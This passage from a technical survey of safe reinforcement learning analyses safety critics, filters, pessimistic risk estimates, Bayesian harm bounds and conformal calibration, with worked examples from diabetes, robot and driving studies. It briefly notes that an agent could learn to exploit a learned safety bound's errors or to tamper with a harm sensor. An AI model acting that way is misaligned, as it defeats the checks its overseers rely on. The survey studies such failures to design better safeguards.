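| 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 54 | 4 |

The last column compares standard deviations. When the error is large, a few recorded actions with greatly overestimated advantages can dominate advantage-weighted regression. The slope-based rule, like a ranking of actions, ignores any error shared by all actions, so the theorem's bound on the rule's bias depends only on how much the mean error varies between actions.

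The theorem describes how much a single update varies when one retrains the critic. It doesn't establish that the slope-based rule is safer, because an update can vary little and still point in a dangerous direction. The constant $F$ can also be large, especially if the network's actions contain little random noise. Advantage-weighted regression needs the critic's estimates only for recorded actions, but the slope-based rule needs them for generated actions, where $\sigma$ may be much larger. The slope-based rule could therefore lose its advantage if the generated actions move far from the data, so it still needs behaviour regularisation.

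In practice, programmers also cap the exponential weights. This limits the variance but introduces a bias, since every action at the cap gets the same weight. Keswani and colleagues replaced FOCAL's rule with a capped version of advantage-weighted regression on two tasks. The cost then fluctuated more during training and exceeded the limit several times, whereas it stayed below the limit with the original rule. This result agrees with the theorem, though two tasks are not much evidence.

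### A different patient

Behaviour regularisation doesn't protect against deployment shift. Even if the policy visits the same states and takes the same actions as in training, the consequences may be different. The true risk $Q_c(s,a)$ then changes while the estimate stays the same, so a critic that had no error in training can be wrong everywhere. The density-ratio bound doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the critic's error for each state-action pair is the same in both settings.

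Kwon and colleagues measured the effect in a simulator of diabetes patients. The agent recommends insulin doses and meals from glucose readings, recent doses and meals, and the time of day. It cannot observe how sensitive a patient is to insulin or how quickly the patient absorbs it. They trained eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms for three age groups and three types of treatment: type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without one. Each policy learned from one simulated patient and then treated patients it had not encountered. Training episodes lasted one simulated day, and test episodes lasted seven.

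The main outcome was time in range, the percentage of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Seven of the eight algorithms kept the training patients in range 83–89% of the time but unseen patients only 74–78%, an average drop of about ten percentage points. The study's example targets were a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5. All seven algorithms met both targets on the training patients and missed both on the unseen patients. The eighth, PCPO, kept patients in range less than 40% of the time in both groups.

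Training on a single patient is a severe test. A policy trained on 20 patients might well transfer better, so the ten-point gap may not be typical of safe reinforcement learning. But the policies' success on the training patients did not indicate that there would be a gap.

Kwon and colleagues then added a safety filter without retraining the policies. It changed time in range on unseen patients by the following number of percentage points:

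| Treatment | PPO-Lag | CPO | Average of all eight algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, with pump | +8.1 | +4.7 | +4.5 |
| Type 2, with pump | +14.2 | +13.5 | +7.8 |
| Type 2, without pump | +4.5 | +5.2 | +4.4 |

PPO-Lag adds a Lagrange multiplier to a common policy-gradient algorithm. The study's headline gain of 13–14% applies only to type 2 patients with a pump. For type 1, Kwon and colleagues report an average gain of 6.08 points, but the eight results average 4.5. The 6.08 figure is close to the average for the six algorithms that improved. Excluding PCPO, the filter added about six points on average across the three treatments, recovering somewhat more than half of the drop.

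Time in range also doesn't capture everything that matters. For type 2 patients without a pump, the filter made glucose levels more variable under three of the algorithms, including PPO-Lag, although the patients spent more time in range.

### How the added filter works

The filter is itself a learned model. It pairs the insulin doses to which the policy assigns the highest probability with each possible meal size, and predicts how the patient's glucose would change after each combination. It then lowers the probability of any combination whose predicted glucose falls below 80 mg/dL or rises too high. The clinical limit for low glucose is 70 mg/dL, so the filter leaves a margin of 10 for prediction errors.

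What the filter does depends on the current glucose level:

| Current glucose (mg/dL) | What the filter does |
|---|---|
| Below 60 | Blocks insulin and gives carbohydrates, without using the prediction |
| 60 to 80 | Leaves the decision to the policy |
| 80 or above | Checks the predicted glucose for each combination |

Kwon and colleagues switch the prediction off between 60 and 80 because slight noise made the filter overreact there, for instance by repeatedly recommending carbohydrates. But this range includes the clinical limit. If a patient is at 78 and falling, the model might correctly predict 60 in half an hour, and the filter wouldn't use it. The simulator has its own rule that rejects insulin below 70, but between 70 and 80 only the policy and general limits on the number and spacing of doses can prevent another dose.

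Kwon and colleagues also prove a guarantee, which assumes that, for any given action, the model has a probability of at most $\alpha$ of overestimating glucose by more than 10 at any point in the prediction period. The argument is the same as for a critic with a known error bound, except that the bound may fail with probability up to $\alpha$. For an action chosen in advance, the chance that the filter accepts it and glucose then falls below 70 is at most $\alpha$. However, the filter chooses among several actions after the model has made its predictions, which brings back the selection effect. If $\alpha$ is 1% and 20 unsafe candidates have independent errors, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 18%. The guarantee also covers only one decision, and deciding every five minutes means 2,016 decisions a week.

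The filter also doesn't strictly forbid any action. It subtracts a finite penalty from the logarithm of the probability of an action that fails the check, so the agent can still choose that action. If every available action receives the same penalty, the probabilities don't change.

Over two hours, the model's predictions were off by 2.8 mg/dL on average, with a root-mean-square error of 4.4. If the errors were normally distributed with that standard deviation, a single prediction would be too high by more than 10 mg/dL about 1% of the time. But the guarantee concerns the largest overestimate during the whole period, which would exceed 10 mg/dL more often.

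### Why the filter transferred better than the policies

The filter probably did better because it adapts to the patient. Its model combines several basic patterns of how glucose can change over time, weighted to fit the patient's own recent data. Suppose a dose lowered the training patient's glucose from 140 to 100, but would lower a new patient's to 60 because that patient is twice as sensitive. The policy has no direct measure of this sensitivity and may recommend the same dose. The model can estimate it from the effect of earlier doses and predict a value near 60.

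The filter's task is also easier, because it predicts a measurable quantity over a short period, whereas a policy has to encode a whole strategy based on long-run costs. The easier task may matter as much as the adaptation, since a simpler model of a similar kind had an average error of 3.2 mg/dL, not much worse than 2.8. The margin of 10 would cover most of either model's errors.

A filter that used fixed rules instead of predictions often made the policies worse. When glucose was high, it gave large insulin doses, which pushed glucose too low. It then recommended food, so glucose swung back and forth. It did better than the learned filter only with weak policies such as PCPO. The learned filter mostly adjusts the probabilities of actions that the policy already favours, so it can't do much if nearly all of them are bad.

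The adaptation depends on the recent past being a good guide to the near future. Kwon and colleagues name unannounced meals and acute stress as events that could invalidate the predictions. The model also needs some history from each patient before it can adapt, and a history of small doses may be little help in predicting the effect of a large one. A sensor that reads 10% too high would use up most of the margin, because a reading of 80 would mean an actual glucose level of about 73.

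Another way to make a filter transfer is to rely less on learning. *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) describes a filter for a four-legged robot, built from a specified model of the robot's motion. Before each movement, the filter uses laser measurements of nearby obstacles to check whether the robot could still brake without colliding. A new arrangement of obstacles changes the measurements but not the way the robot brakes, so the check should remain valid. In unseen simulated environments, the robot's rate of reaching its goal was up to 42 percentage points higher than with one earlier method and up to 61 points higher than with another. On two real courses, it succeeded in 73% and 77% of attempts.

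These results depend on how the policy was trained as well as on the filter. The policy learned with the filter on, using exact information about how the filter would change each action. When Cinun and Hu replaced this information with a crude approximation during training, success in a very different environment fell from 61.4% to 6.2%. Training with the filter had evidently taught the policy to avoid situations where the filter would have to intervene.

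### A critic on uneven ground

Deployment shift can also make the safety critic less accurate, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* found for a simulated four-legged robot. The critic predicts whether the robot will stay on its feet over a short period. It learned on flat ground and was tested with random pushes on flat and uneven ground. The comparison also included a critic modelled on SafeFall, an earlier method for predicting falls.

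*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* uses "false positive" for an unsafe episode that the critic predicted to be safe, which is the reverse of the usual meaning in fault detection. The table lists these episodes as missed failures and uses "false alarm" for safe episodes that were predicted to be unsafe.

| | New critic, flat | New critic, uneven | SafeFall, flat | SafeFall, uneven |
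|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed failures | 8.0% | 17.6% | 16.8% | 24.8% |
| False alarms | 7.4% | 6.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Average warning before a predicted failure | 0.60 s | 0.50 s | 0.24 s | 0.34 s |

On uneven ground, the new critic's share of missed failures more than doubled, to slightly above SafeFall's share on flat ground. False alarms became a little rarer for both critics. Their errors therefore shifted in the dangerous direction, towards predicting safety too often.

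The exact percentages are doubtful because they conflict with the paper's reported overall accuracy of about 62% for the new critic on flat ground. If the critic misclassified 8.0% of unsafe episodes and 7.4% of safe ones, its accuracy would be at least 92%. If both figures were shares of all episodes, it would be about 85%. The increase in missed failures is more credible than the individual values because it appears for both critics.

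These rates may also understate the problem for a filter, because they cover only the last five steps of each episode (a tenth of a second), when a fall is easiest to recognise and hardest to prevent. The average warning time leaves out failures that the critic missed.

Predicting further ahead did not reliably help either. In a separate test with stronger pushes, predicting the next half second generally gave better results than predicting a full second. The longer-range critic was harder to train and tended to become too cautious under changed conditions, so its filter intervened too often. The missed failures in the table, by contrast, occurred even though the new critic already favours the more pessimistic predictions from an ensemble of five networks.

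## Acting on a pessimistic estimate of the risk

The critic on uneven ground missed failures although it already leaned towards the more pessimistic of its predictions. The idea behind such pessimism is nevertheless sound. Let $U(s,a)$ be an upper estimate of the risk and $\kappa$ the highest risk the agent may accept. If $Q_c(s,a)\le U(s,a)$ for every action the agent considers, then its chosen action $\hat a$ satisfies

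$$Q_c(s,\hat a)\le U(s,\hat a)\le\kappa .$$

Choosing actions for their low estimated risk favours those whose risk is underestimated. A pessimistic estimate prevents this if it is at least as high as the true risk for every action, however many actions the agent compares and however it chooses among them.

However, the condition must hold for *every* action, which is much stronger than requiring it for a single action. Suppose each upper estimate is correct with 95% probability. With 100 actions and independent errors, the chance that all 100 are correct is 0.6%, and a search for low estimates tends to find the incorrect ones. For all 100 to be correct with 95% probability, each must be correct with about 99.95% probability. If the errors are normally distributed, this raises the necessary margin from 1.6 to 3.3 standard deviations.

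Take again 100 actions that each fail 10% of the time, a critic whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.03, and a filter with a threshold of 0.05. The filter now adds a margin to each estimate before comparing it with the threshold:

| Margin | Chance that at least one of the 100 risky actions passes | Chance that an action with a true risk of 0.01 passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 91% |
| 0.03 | 32% | 63% |
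| 0.045 | 7% | 43% |

The last column shows the drawback: with the largest margin, the filter blocks more than half of the actions that fail only once in 100 attempts.

Adding the same margin to every action's estimated risk works like lowering the threshold and does not change their ranking. A margin that grows with the uncertainty of each estimate also changes the ranking. In the earlier example with one familiar action (risk 0.08) and twenty poorly understood ones (risk 0.12), an unfamiliar action had the lowest estimate 99% of the time. Adding two standard deviations to each estimate lowers that figure to about 9%.

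These calculations assume that the designer knows how large the errors are, but in practice the designer has to estimate this too.

### Disagreement between critics

A common method is to train several critics and see how much they disagree. The algorithm CAL, which Wu and colleagues proposed as a remedy for the underestimation they had measured, trains $E$ critics that differ only in their random initial weights. It replaces the single cost estimate with

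$$\hat Q_c^{\text{up}}(s,a)=\text{mean}_i\,\hat Q_c^i(s,a)+k\cdot\text{std}_i\,\hat Q_c^i(s,a),$$

where the mean and standard deviation are taken over the critics. In the earlier example with a cost limit of 25, a true cost of 27 and an estimate of 24, the penalty weight $\lambda$ fell when it ought to have risen. Suppose that 24 is the mean of four critics' estimates, 22, 23, 24 and 27. Their standard deviation is 1.87. With $k=2$ the upper estimate is 27.7 and the weight rises, as it should. With $k=0.5$ the upper estimate is 24.9, and the weight still falls.

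Wu and colleagues call the result an approximate upper bound with high confidence, and illustrate this with $k=2$ on two tasks. But in CAL they set $k$ to 0.5 on all benchmark tasks except one, where they used 0.8. With $k=0.5$, the true cost would lie below the upper estimate only 69% of the time if it were distributed like the critics' estimates. The chosen $k$ is better read as a setting that worked well on these tasks than as a confidence level.

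The larger problem is that all the critics learn from the same data, and an error they share doesn't show up as disagreement. With four critics, $k=2$ and independent normal errors, the upper estimate is below the true risk 2% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, this happens 30% of the time. Adding critics hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would only reduce this to 25%.

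Disagreement among the critics fails most completely as a warning of risk where the data contain no failures. The critics may then all estimate a risk of about zero, so the standard deviation of their estimates is also about zero, and adding a multiple of it barely changes the estimate. Something similar happened in one of Wu and colleagues' navigation tasks, where the upper estimate did not lie above the true cost early in training. They attribute this to costs being rare in that task.

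### How well CAL works

Pessimism shrinks the set of policies that the agent considers safe, so CAL also tries to make the critics agree sooner. It replaces the penalty weight in the policy update with

$$\tilde\lambda=\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\nu\,(\hat J_c^{\text{up}}-d)\big),$$

where $\hat J_c^{\text{up}}$ is the average upper estimate for the policy and $\nu$ is a positive constant. With $\lambda=5$, $\nu=10$ and a limit of 25, an upper estimate of 25.2 immediately gives a weight of 7, and an estimate of 24.8 gives 3. The ordinary multiplier would take many small steps to react. Wu and colleagues prove that, for large enough $\nu$, the updates to the policy and the multiplier become smaller near a locally best policy. The agent then collects more data about similar behaviour, the critics' estimates move closer together, and the margin shrinks.

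In the experiments, the standard deviation between the critics decayed towards zero while the upper estimate approached the true cost from above. This is how the method should work, but the standard deviation alone could not have confirmed it, because it would also decay to zero if all the critics converged to the same wrong value.

Wu and colleagues compared CAL with three other algorithms that reuse old experience, on navigation tasks with obstacles and running tasks with a speed limit. Each result averages six training runs. CAL did better than all three when data were scarce. It also needed far fewer samples to reach about the same reward as the best algorithms that learn only from fresh data. None of those fresh-data algorithms stayed within the cost limit on every task.

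Removing the pessimism by setting $k=0$ led to many more violations, and on two navigation tasks the agent never learned a policy that kept within the limit. A larger $k$ generally lowered the cost, but too large a value also lowered the reward. CAL's advantage could have come partly from training its networks more often than the other algorithms did, at 20 times per step on most tasks. But on the two tasks where Wu and colleagues tested this, training the other algorithms more often raised their rewards without making them satisfy the constraint.

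CAL was also tested on a real advertising platform, using 204.8 million bids for 47,244 advertisers over four weeks. The policy could change only once a week, and the constraint was each advertiser's target return on spending. In the last two weeks, CAL violated the target in 18.2% and 17.3% of cases, compared with 19.5–23.1% for the other algorithms, and brought in more than twice the payments of the next best one. Pessimism didn't reduce revenue compared with these alternatives. But more than one case in six still broke the constraint, so an upper estimate that works well on benchmarks doesn't guarantee that a policy will meet its constraints in real use.

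### A critic trained to overestimate

One can also build pessimism into a critic's training, which does not require several critics to disagree. An early example is the method that Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, developed for agents that have to learn with few failures. Their critic estimates the probability of failure and minimises

$$\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\hat Q_c(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[\hat Q_c(s,a)\big]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(\hat Q_c(s,a)-\text{target}(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

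The last term is the usual one and pulls each estimate towards its one-step target. The first term, weighted by $\beta$, lowers the estimates for recorded actions and raises them for the actions the current policy would take in the same states.

If the critic were a table with a separate entry for each state and action, one could solve for the minimum by setting the derivative to zero. Writing $\pi_D(a|s)$ for the share of action $a$ among the recorded actions in state $s$, this gives

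$$\hat Q_c(s,a)=\text{target}(s,a)+\beta\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_D(a|s)}-1\right).$$

The ratio is a density ratio for actions, so the estimate rises most for actions that the policy now takes much more often than they appear in the data. It makes sense to be cautious about those actions, but the estimate also *falls* for actions that the policy takes less often than they appear in the data.

Suppose the data contain 80% left turns and 20% right turns, the current policy turns left 20% of the time and right 80%, and $\beta=0.05$. One update then adds 0.15 to the estimate for a right turn and subtracts about 0.04 from the estimate for a left turn. Averaged over the policy's own choices, the change is +0.11. This average change is never negative, so the method overestimates the risk of the policy as a whole if the targets are accurate. A filter would need an upper bound for every action, and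 the method does not give one. For example, a left turn with a true risk of 0.08 could get an estimate of 0.04 and pass a threshold of 0.05.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues use the critic as a filter. The agent draws up to 100 actions from its policy and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. This favours actions whose estimates were lowered in training. The policy draws such actions less often, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it.

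Their main theorem bounds the failure probability after each policy update. With high probability,

$$J_c(\pi_{\text{new}})\le d+\zeta-\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma A\sqrt{2K}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $d$ is the permitted failure probability, and $\zeta$ is the sampling error in measuring how often the previous policy failed. $\Delta$ is the critic's average overestimate of how much an action adds to the risk. $K$ is the limit on how far one update may move the policy, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. $A$ is the largest average change in risk that the new policy's actions cause in any state.

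The last term can be very large. With $\gamma=0.99$, $K=0.01$ and $A=0.01$, it is 14, which is uninformative as a bound on a probability. An average overestimate of 0.14 would cancel this term, but that is fourteen times the largest true change in risk. The theorem also holds when the critic underestimates the risk, but $\Delta$ is then negative and loosens the bound. The theorem explains how overestimation would help, but does not establish that a trained network overestimates by enough.

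Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, including steering a car through a maze with traps and making a four-legged robot walk. The method reduced failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or better rewards. An alternative that used disagreement between critics also came close to zero failures, but later in training. A stricter limit reduced failures but slowed learning.

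Even with a limit of zero, quite a few failures occurred in the first 500 or so episodes. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute them mainly to the critic's approximation error early in training, which they say they "cannot account for precisely in the theoretical results". Some early failures are unavoidable in their setting, because the critic learns to recognise failures only from examples of them.

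If the data are fixed, researchers can instead train the critic on generated examples. In *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025) generate actions that resemble or slightly distort the recorded ones, and use a classifier to identify those that are unsafe or unfamiliar. During training, they raise the estimated cost of these actions and lower their estimated reward. They report better safety than earlier methods on a standard set of offline tasks. However, the correction depends on a second learned model, because it is not applied to unsafe actions that the classifier misses.

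### Remembering past dangers

In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao and colleagues describe their method MICE, which applies the pessimism near known dangers. MICE keeps a memory of states in which the agent recently incurred a cost. When the agent reaches a new state, MICE finds the ten most similar stored states and computes an extra, "intrinsic" cost that is higher the closer they are to the new state. The critic then learns from the sum of the real cost and a weighted intrinsic cost.

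The weight is meant to adapt to the critic's error, rising when $\hat Q_c$ is below the true value and falling when it is above. The true value is what the critic is being trained to estimate, so in practice Gao and colleagues replace it with the total discounted cost in episodes sampled with the current policy.

This substitute is reasonable when costs are frequent, but it can push the weight the wrong way when they are rare. If 1% of episodes end in a failure with a cost of 100, the true expected cost is 1, but an average over ten episodes is zero about 90% of the time. In those cases, a critic that correctly estimates 1 would appear too pessimistic, and the method would reduce the intrinsic cost just because no failure had occurred lately.

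The weight also fades with time. The formula multiplies it by $\gamma^n$ at the $n$-th update, so with $\gamma=0.99$ and no measured error, only about 1% of the original weight is left after 30 updates. Because the weight fades, Gao and colleagues can prove that the critic converges to the true cost. The proof assumes a finite table and infinitely many visits to every state and action, conditions under which an ordinary critic would converge too. It therefore gives little information about the early period, when pessimism matters most.

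Gao and colleagues trained agents on four navigation and four running tasks, with six runs each. MICE had considerably fewer violations than the other algorithms at a similar reward, and on the running tasks it stayed within the limit throughout training. Its cost estimates were clearly higher than those of the other algorithms, and the gap between its estimates and the true cost approached zero.

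In one test, Gao and colleagues replaced the intrinsic cost with a constant added everywhere. All three constants they tried gave a worse policy, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. So where pessimism is applied matters as well as how much, and more of it is not always safer. The memory can identify where to apply it only for dangers that resemble earlier ones. It also depends on accurate cost signals. The simulators' cost signals had no noise, and the researchers warn that real ones may be less reliable.

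### Leaving out the lowest quantiles

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) presents COX-Q, which combines pessimistic cost estimates with a way of limiting the risks of exploration. Several critics each output a list of quantiles for the total cost. COX-Q merges the lists, sorts the values, and discards the lowest ones before computing the training target. If one critic outputs 0, 2 and 10 and another outputs 1, 3 and 14, the average of all six values is 5, and discarding the lowest two raises it to 7.25.

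Unlike adding a multiple of the critics' disagreement, discarding quantiles works even if the critics agree completely, as long as the quantiles within each list differ. It still fails if no critic has learned of any danger, because the remaining quantiles are all zero. The main limitation Li, Kooij and Spaan name is that merging the lists makes all the critics learn from the same mixed distribution, so they may become too similar to indicate uncertainty about unfamiliar actions. The critics in CAL each learn from their own estimate of the next step, which should preserve somewhat more disagreement.

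On navigation tasks, where costs are rare, discarding quantiles slowed learning too much. Li, Kooij and Spaan therefore kept all the quantiles and updated the policy with an upper estimate based on CVaR. The critics' bias eventually settled near zero, but early in training the critics still underestimated the cost and the agent exceeded the limit. They conclude that underestimation is the main bottleneck in tasks with rare costs, more so than how the agent explores.

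They also tested the method in a driving simulator with a very low cost limit. The table compares it with CAL and with ORAC, an earlier method that explores towards higher estimated reward and lower estimated cost. Each cell gives the results for overtaking, an intersection and a T-junction, in that order. A timeout means the car did not reach its goal within 60 seconds.

| Method | Collisions in 2,000 test episodes | Timeouts in the same episodes | Collisions and departures from the road in training |
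|---|---|---|---|
| CAL | 186 / 23 / 36 | 1 / 1 / 17 | 1,544 / 739 / 1,675 |
| ORAC | 97 / 18 / 28 | 887 / 12 / 86 | 3,215 / 3,589 / 3,837 |
| COX-Q | 99 / 12 / 21 | 0 / 0 / 5 | 1,665 / 1,123 / 1,794 |

COX-Q had about half as many collisions as CAL in the tests, but slightly more unsafe events during training. ORAC was as safe as COX-Q in overtaking but failed to finish in 44% of episodes. Li, Kooij and Spaan gave ORAC the same kind of critics as COX-Q, so the difference between the two comes from exploration, not from the risk estimate.

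These figures come from a single training run per method. CAL ran with one update per step instead of the 20 it was designed for, because more updates would have made it too cautious. No method came close to meeting the safety limit. Each violation counts as 10 and the limit was an average of 0.01 per episode, which would allow about one violation in 1,000 episodes. In overtaking, COX-Q had 103 violations in 2,000 episodes, including four in which the car left the road. The simulated cars change lanes instantly and without signalling, so some of the collisions may have been unavoidable.

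### A Bayesian bound on harm

All these methods produce an upper estimate without a proof that it is high enough. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask whether Bayesian reasoning can supply such a proof. They consider a list of theories, each of which gives probabilities for future observations and for harm after any action. One theory, $\tau^*$, is true. Given the data $D$, each theory $\tau$ has a posterior probability $P(\tau\mid D)$. A safety filter has to bound the probability of harm under $\tau^*$ without knowing which theory that is.

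Suppose that there are three theories:

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 |

The average probability of harm is the sum of the products, 0.036, so a filter with a threshold of 0.05 would allow the action. Bengio and colleagues instead look for the theory with the highest product, one that is both plausible and cautious, and use its prediction. Here that is theory 2, which gives a probability of harm of 0.20, so the filter rejects the action.

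If the observations are independent draws from the same distribution, this rule is eventually safe. As data accumulate, the true theory ends up with the highest posterior. Let $h(\tau)$ be the probability of harm according to $\tau$, and let $\tilde\tau$ be the theory with the highest product. Then

$$P(\tilde\tau\mid D)\,h(\tilde\tau)\ \ge\ P(\tau^*\mid D)\,h(\tau^*).$$

Since $P(\tilde\tau\mid D)$ is at most $P(\tau^*\mid D)$, $h(\tilde\tau)$ is at least $h(\tau^*)$. The argument works for all actions at once, so it still holds when an agent searches for actions with a low bound.

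But the guarantee holds only after some unspecified amount of data. Until then, the true theory may have a low posterior probability. If theory 3 in the example is true, the actual probability of harm is 0.90, and even the cautious estimate of 0.20 is far too low.

An agent's observations are usually not independent, because its past actions influence what it sees next. The true theory's posterior probability may then never become the highest, but it is unlikely to fall far below its prior. The reciprocal of this posterior, $1/P(\tau^*\mid D)$, does not increase on average, so the chance that it ever grows to $1/\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. Therefore, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior of the true theory never falls below $\delta$ times its prior.

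Bengio and colleagues use this to decide which theories a filter may ignore. The filter ranks theories by posterior and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction $q$ of the combined posterior of itself and all theories ranked above it. If $q$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the filter keeps the true theory at all times. When this happens, the highest probability of harm under any kept theory is an upper bound on the true probability of harm, for every action and at every time.

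With $q=0.05$, the list in the example contains theories 1 and 2, so the estimate is 0.20. With $q=0.005$, it also contains theory 3, and the estimate rises to 0.90. Setting $q=0.005$ would be enough for 95% confidence if the true theory had a prior above 0.1. A filter designed for this much confidence must therefore reject the action because of theory 3, which is 99% likely to be false.

### The exploding bandit

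Bengio and colleagues tested their filters in a small simulation with ten actions. Each action has ten known features, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to the reward. Random noise then raises or lowers the reward. If the reward exceeds a certain level, an explosion ends the episode, so seeking higher rewards makes an explosion more likely. Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists is a theory, and the agent can compute the posterior over these theories exactly.

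In 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps, the filter rarely rejected an action when $q$ was close to 1, and the agent often died. When $q$ was close to 0, the filter rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. The rule based on the highest product was similarly cautious. With intermediate values of $q$, the filter performed much like one that used the plain average over theories, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse.

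The plain average had an advantage in this experiment because the agent's prior was exactly the distribution from which the simulation drew the hidden list. A Bayesian average with the correct prior already accounts for the optimiser's curse. Caution should help more when the prior is wrong, but the experiment did not test this.

A guarantee with 95% confidence would require $q$ to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, where the filter blocks nearly everything. In practice, larger values of $q$ often still gave an upper bound on the probability of harm, but mainly for less dangerous actions. When $q$ was large, the estimate was usually too low for actions with a true probability of harm of 0.5. A bound that holds in 90% of cases can therefore still fail for most of the actions the filter is meant to stop.

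### What the Bayesian bound assumes

The true theory must have a prior above zero. If it is missing from the list, then with independent data the posterior concentrates on the listed theories that predict the observations best. These may predict ordinary events almost perfectly and still be wrong about a rare kind of harm. A longer list is more likely to include the true theory, but it also spreads the prior over more theories, so $q$ has to be smaller.

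The data must also distinguish between the theories. If two theories differ only on an action the agent has never taken, no amount of data without that action will change their relative probability. With dependent data, the filter remains safe in this case if $q$ is small enough, because it keeps both theories, but it also continues to reject the action for as long as the agent avoids it.

Calculating the bound means computing the posterior and searching it for cautious theories whenever the agent proposes an action. This is easy for 1,024 theories but not for theories about the real world. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to approximate the posterior, and list the resulting error as an open problem. An agent might learn to propose actions that exploit the network's errors. The bound would then be another learned risk criterion, with the weakness to optimisation that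 it was meant to avoid.

Harm must also be represented correctly. In one theory, $H=1$ could mean that harm has occurred, and in another, that a sensor has recorded harm. The two theories make the same predictions as long as the sensor works. If it fails, the recorded data will support the second theory, under which disabling the sensor prevents "harm". Bengio and colleagues offer a partial answer. Until the first failure, a filter with a small enough $q$ keeps both theories. If the correct theory counts tampering with the sensor as harmful, the filter can reject the first attempt to tamper.

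### The price of pessimism

A pessimistic agent loses reward whenever it rejects an action that would have been safe. That may be worthwhile if an accident is much worse than a delay. But rejecting every action is not always safe. In the bandit simulation, the episode ends when the filter does this. A car in traffic can't end the episode, and stopping because every manoeuvre looks too risky may itself be dangerous.

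Pessimism can also prevent the agent from correcting an overestimate of risk. Suppose that an action has a true risk of 0.02, the critics estimate it at 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the filter adds one standard deviation. The resulting 0.06 exceeds the threshold of 0.05, so the agent never takes the action and never learns that it is safe. If the critics underestimate a risk, the agent takes the action and eventually sees it fail, so it can correct the estimate. Without intervention, a pessimistic agent's remaining errors will therefore tend to be unnecessary refusals. These errors favour safety, but they can leave the agent almost useless.

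One reply is to let the agent extend its range of actions gradually. *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) trained a real one-tenth-scale car to drive fast over rough ground. The car started at low speeds, which are generally safe, and the method raised the speed limit only when the critics' uncertainty about actions near the current limit was low. Data from slightly slower driving therefore reduced the uncertainty about slightly faster driving.

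RACER merges the return distributions predicted by several critics and maximises the CVaR of the mixture. If one critic predicts a return of 10 with certainty and another predicts 0 with certainty, their average is 5, but the mixture's CVaR at $\alpha=50\%$ is 0, so the agent avoids actions on which the critics disagree. The method raised the car's final speed by more than 10% and more than halved the number of failures during training. Caution and performance are not always opposed, because a car that crashes less often spends more of its time learning to drive.

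The approach needs a known direction from safe to risky, such as increasing speed, and dangers that increase gradually enough for the critics to detect them in time. Stachowicz and Levine do not claim to guarantee safety. They write that a true guarantee in such complex environments would require a very conservative policy.

COX-Q addresses this problem by using the estimated cost to limit exploration. When the estimated cost is below the limit, the agent explores in the direction of higher reward, but only as far as the estimated average cost allows. When the estimate is above the limit, the agent looks for a direction that raises the reward without raising the cost. In the driving tests, this avoided nearly all of ORAC's timeouts. Li, Kooij and Spaan derive the rule assuming that the cost estimates are accurate, and they acknowledge that it cannot control the cost early in training, when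 the estimates are inaccurate.

Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour. If the mentor takes an action that the filter would have refused and no harm follows, the theories that predicted harm lose probability, and the agent learns from this without taking the risk itself. But one harmless demonstration is weak evidence against a small risk. If a theory predicts harm in 2% of cases, it takes about 150 harmless demonstrations to reduce its probability, relative to that of a theory that predicts no harm, to a twentieth of its starting value.

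## Calibrating and verifying a learned criterion with fresh data

A pessimistic estimate protects an agent only if the designer knows roughly how wrong the critic can be. The designer can estimate this by keeping some observations out of training and comparing the trained critic's predictions with them. Such calibration data can support a guarantee even if the critic is badly wrong, because the guarantee depends on how the data were sampled and not on the model. Bayesian bounds, by contrast, hold only if the true theory is among those the agent considers.

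### Conformal risk control

Suppose a robot has carried out 1,000 proposed actions in a simulator, each in a separate situation, and the designer has recorded which led to a failure. The designer wants to add a filter that passes only actions whose estimated risk is below a threshold, and wants at most 1% of all proposals to pass the filter and then fail.

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2024, turns these records into a threshold. Let $\lambda$ be a setting for which larger values are safer, here the strictness of the filter. Let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss in case $i$, which is never more than $B$. The rule picks the smallest $\lambda$ for which

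$$\frac{1}{n+1}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\lambda)+B\Big)\le\alpha .$$

The extra $B$ stands for the next case, whose loss is still unknown. In the example, the loss is 1 if the threshold lets an action through and the action fails, and 0 otherwise. With $n=1{,}000$ and $\alpha=0.01$, the recorded losses can sum to at most 9, so the designer uses the loosest threshold that lets through no more than nine of the recorded failures.

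The rule guarantees that the expected loss in the next case is at most $\alpha$. This guarantee requires that a stricter setting never increases the loss, that some setting is always safe enough (here, blocking everything), and that the $n+1$ cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

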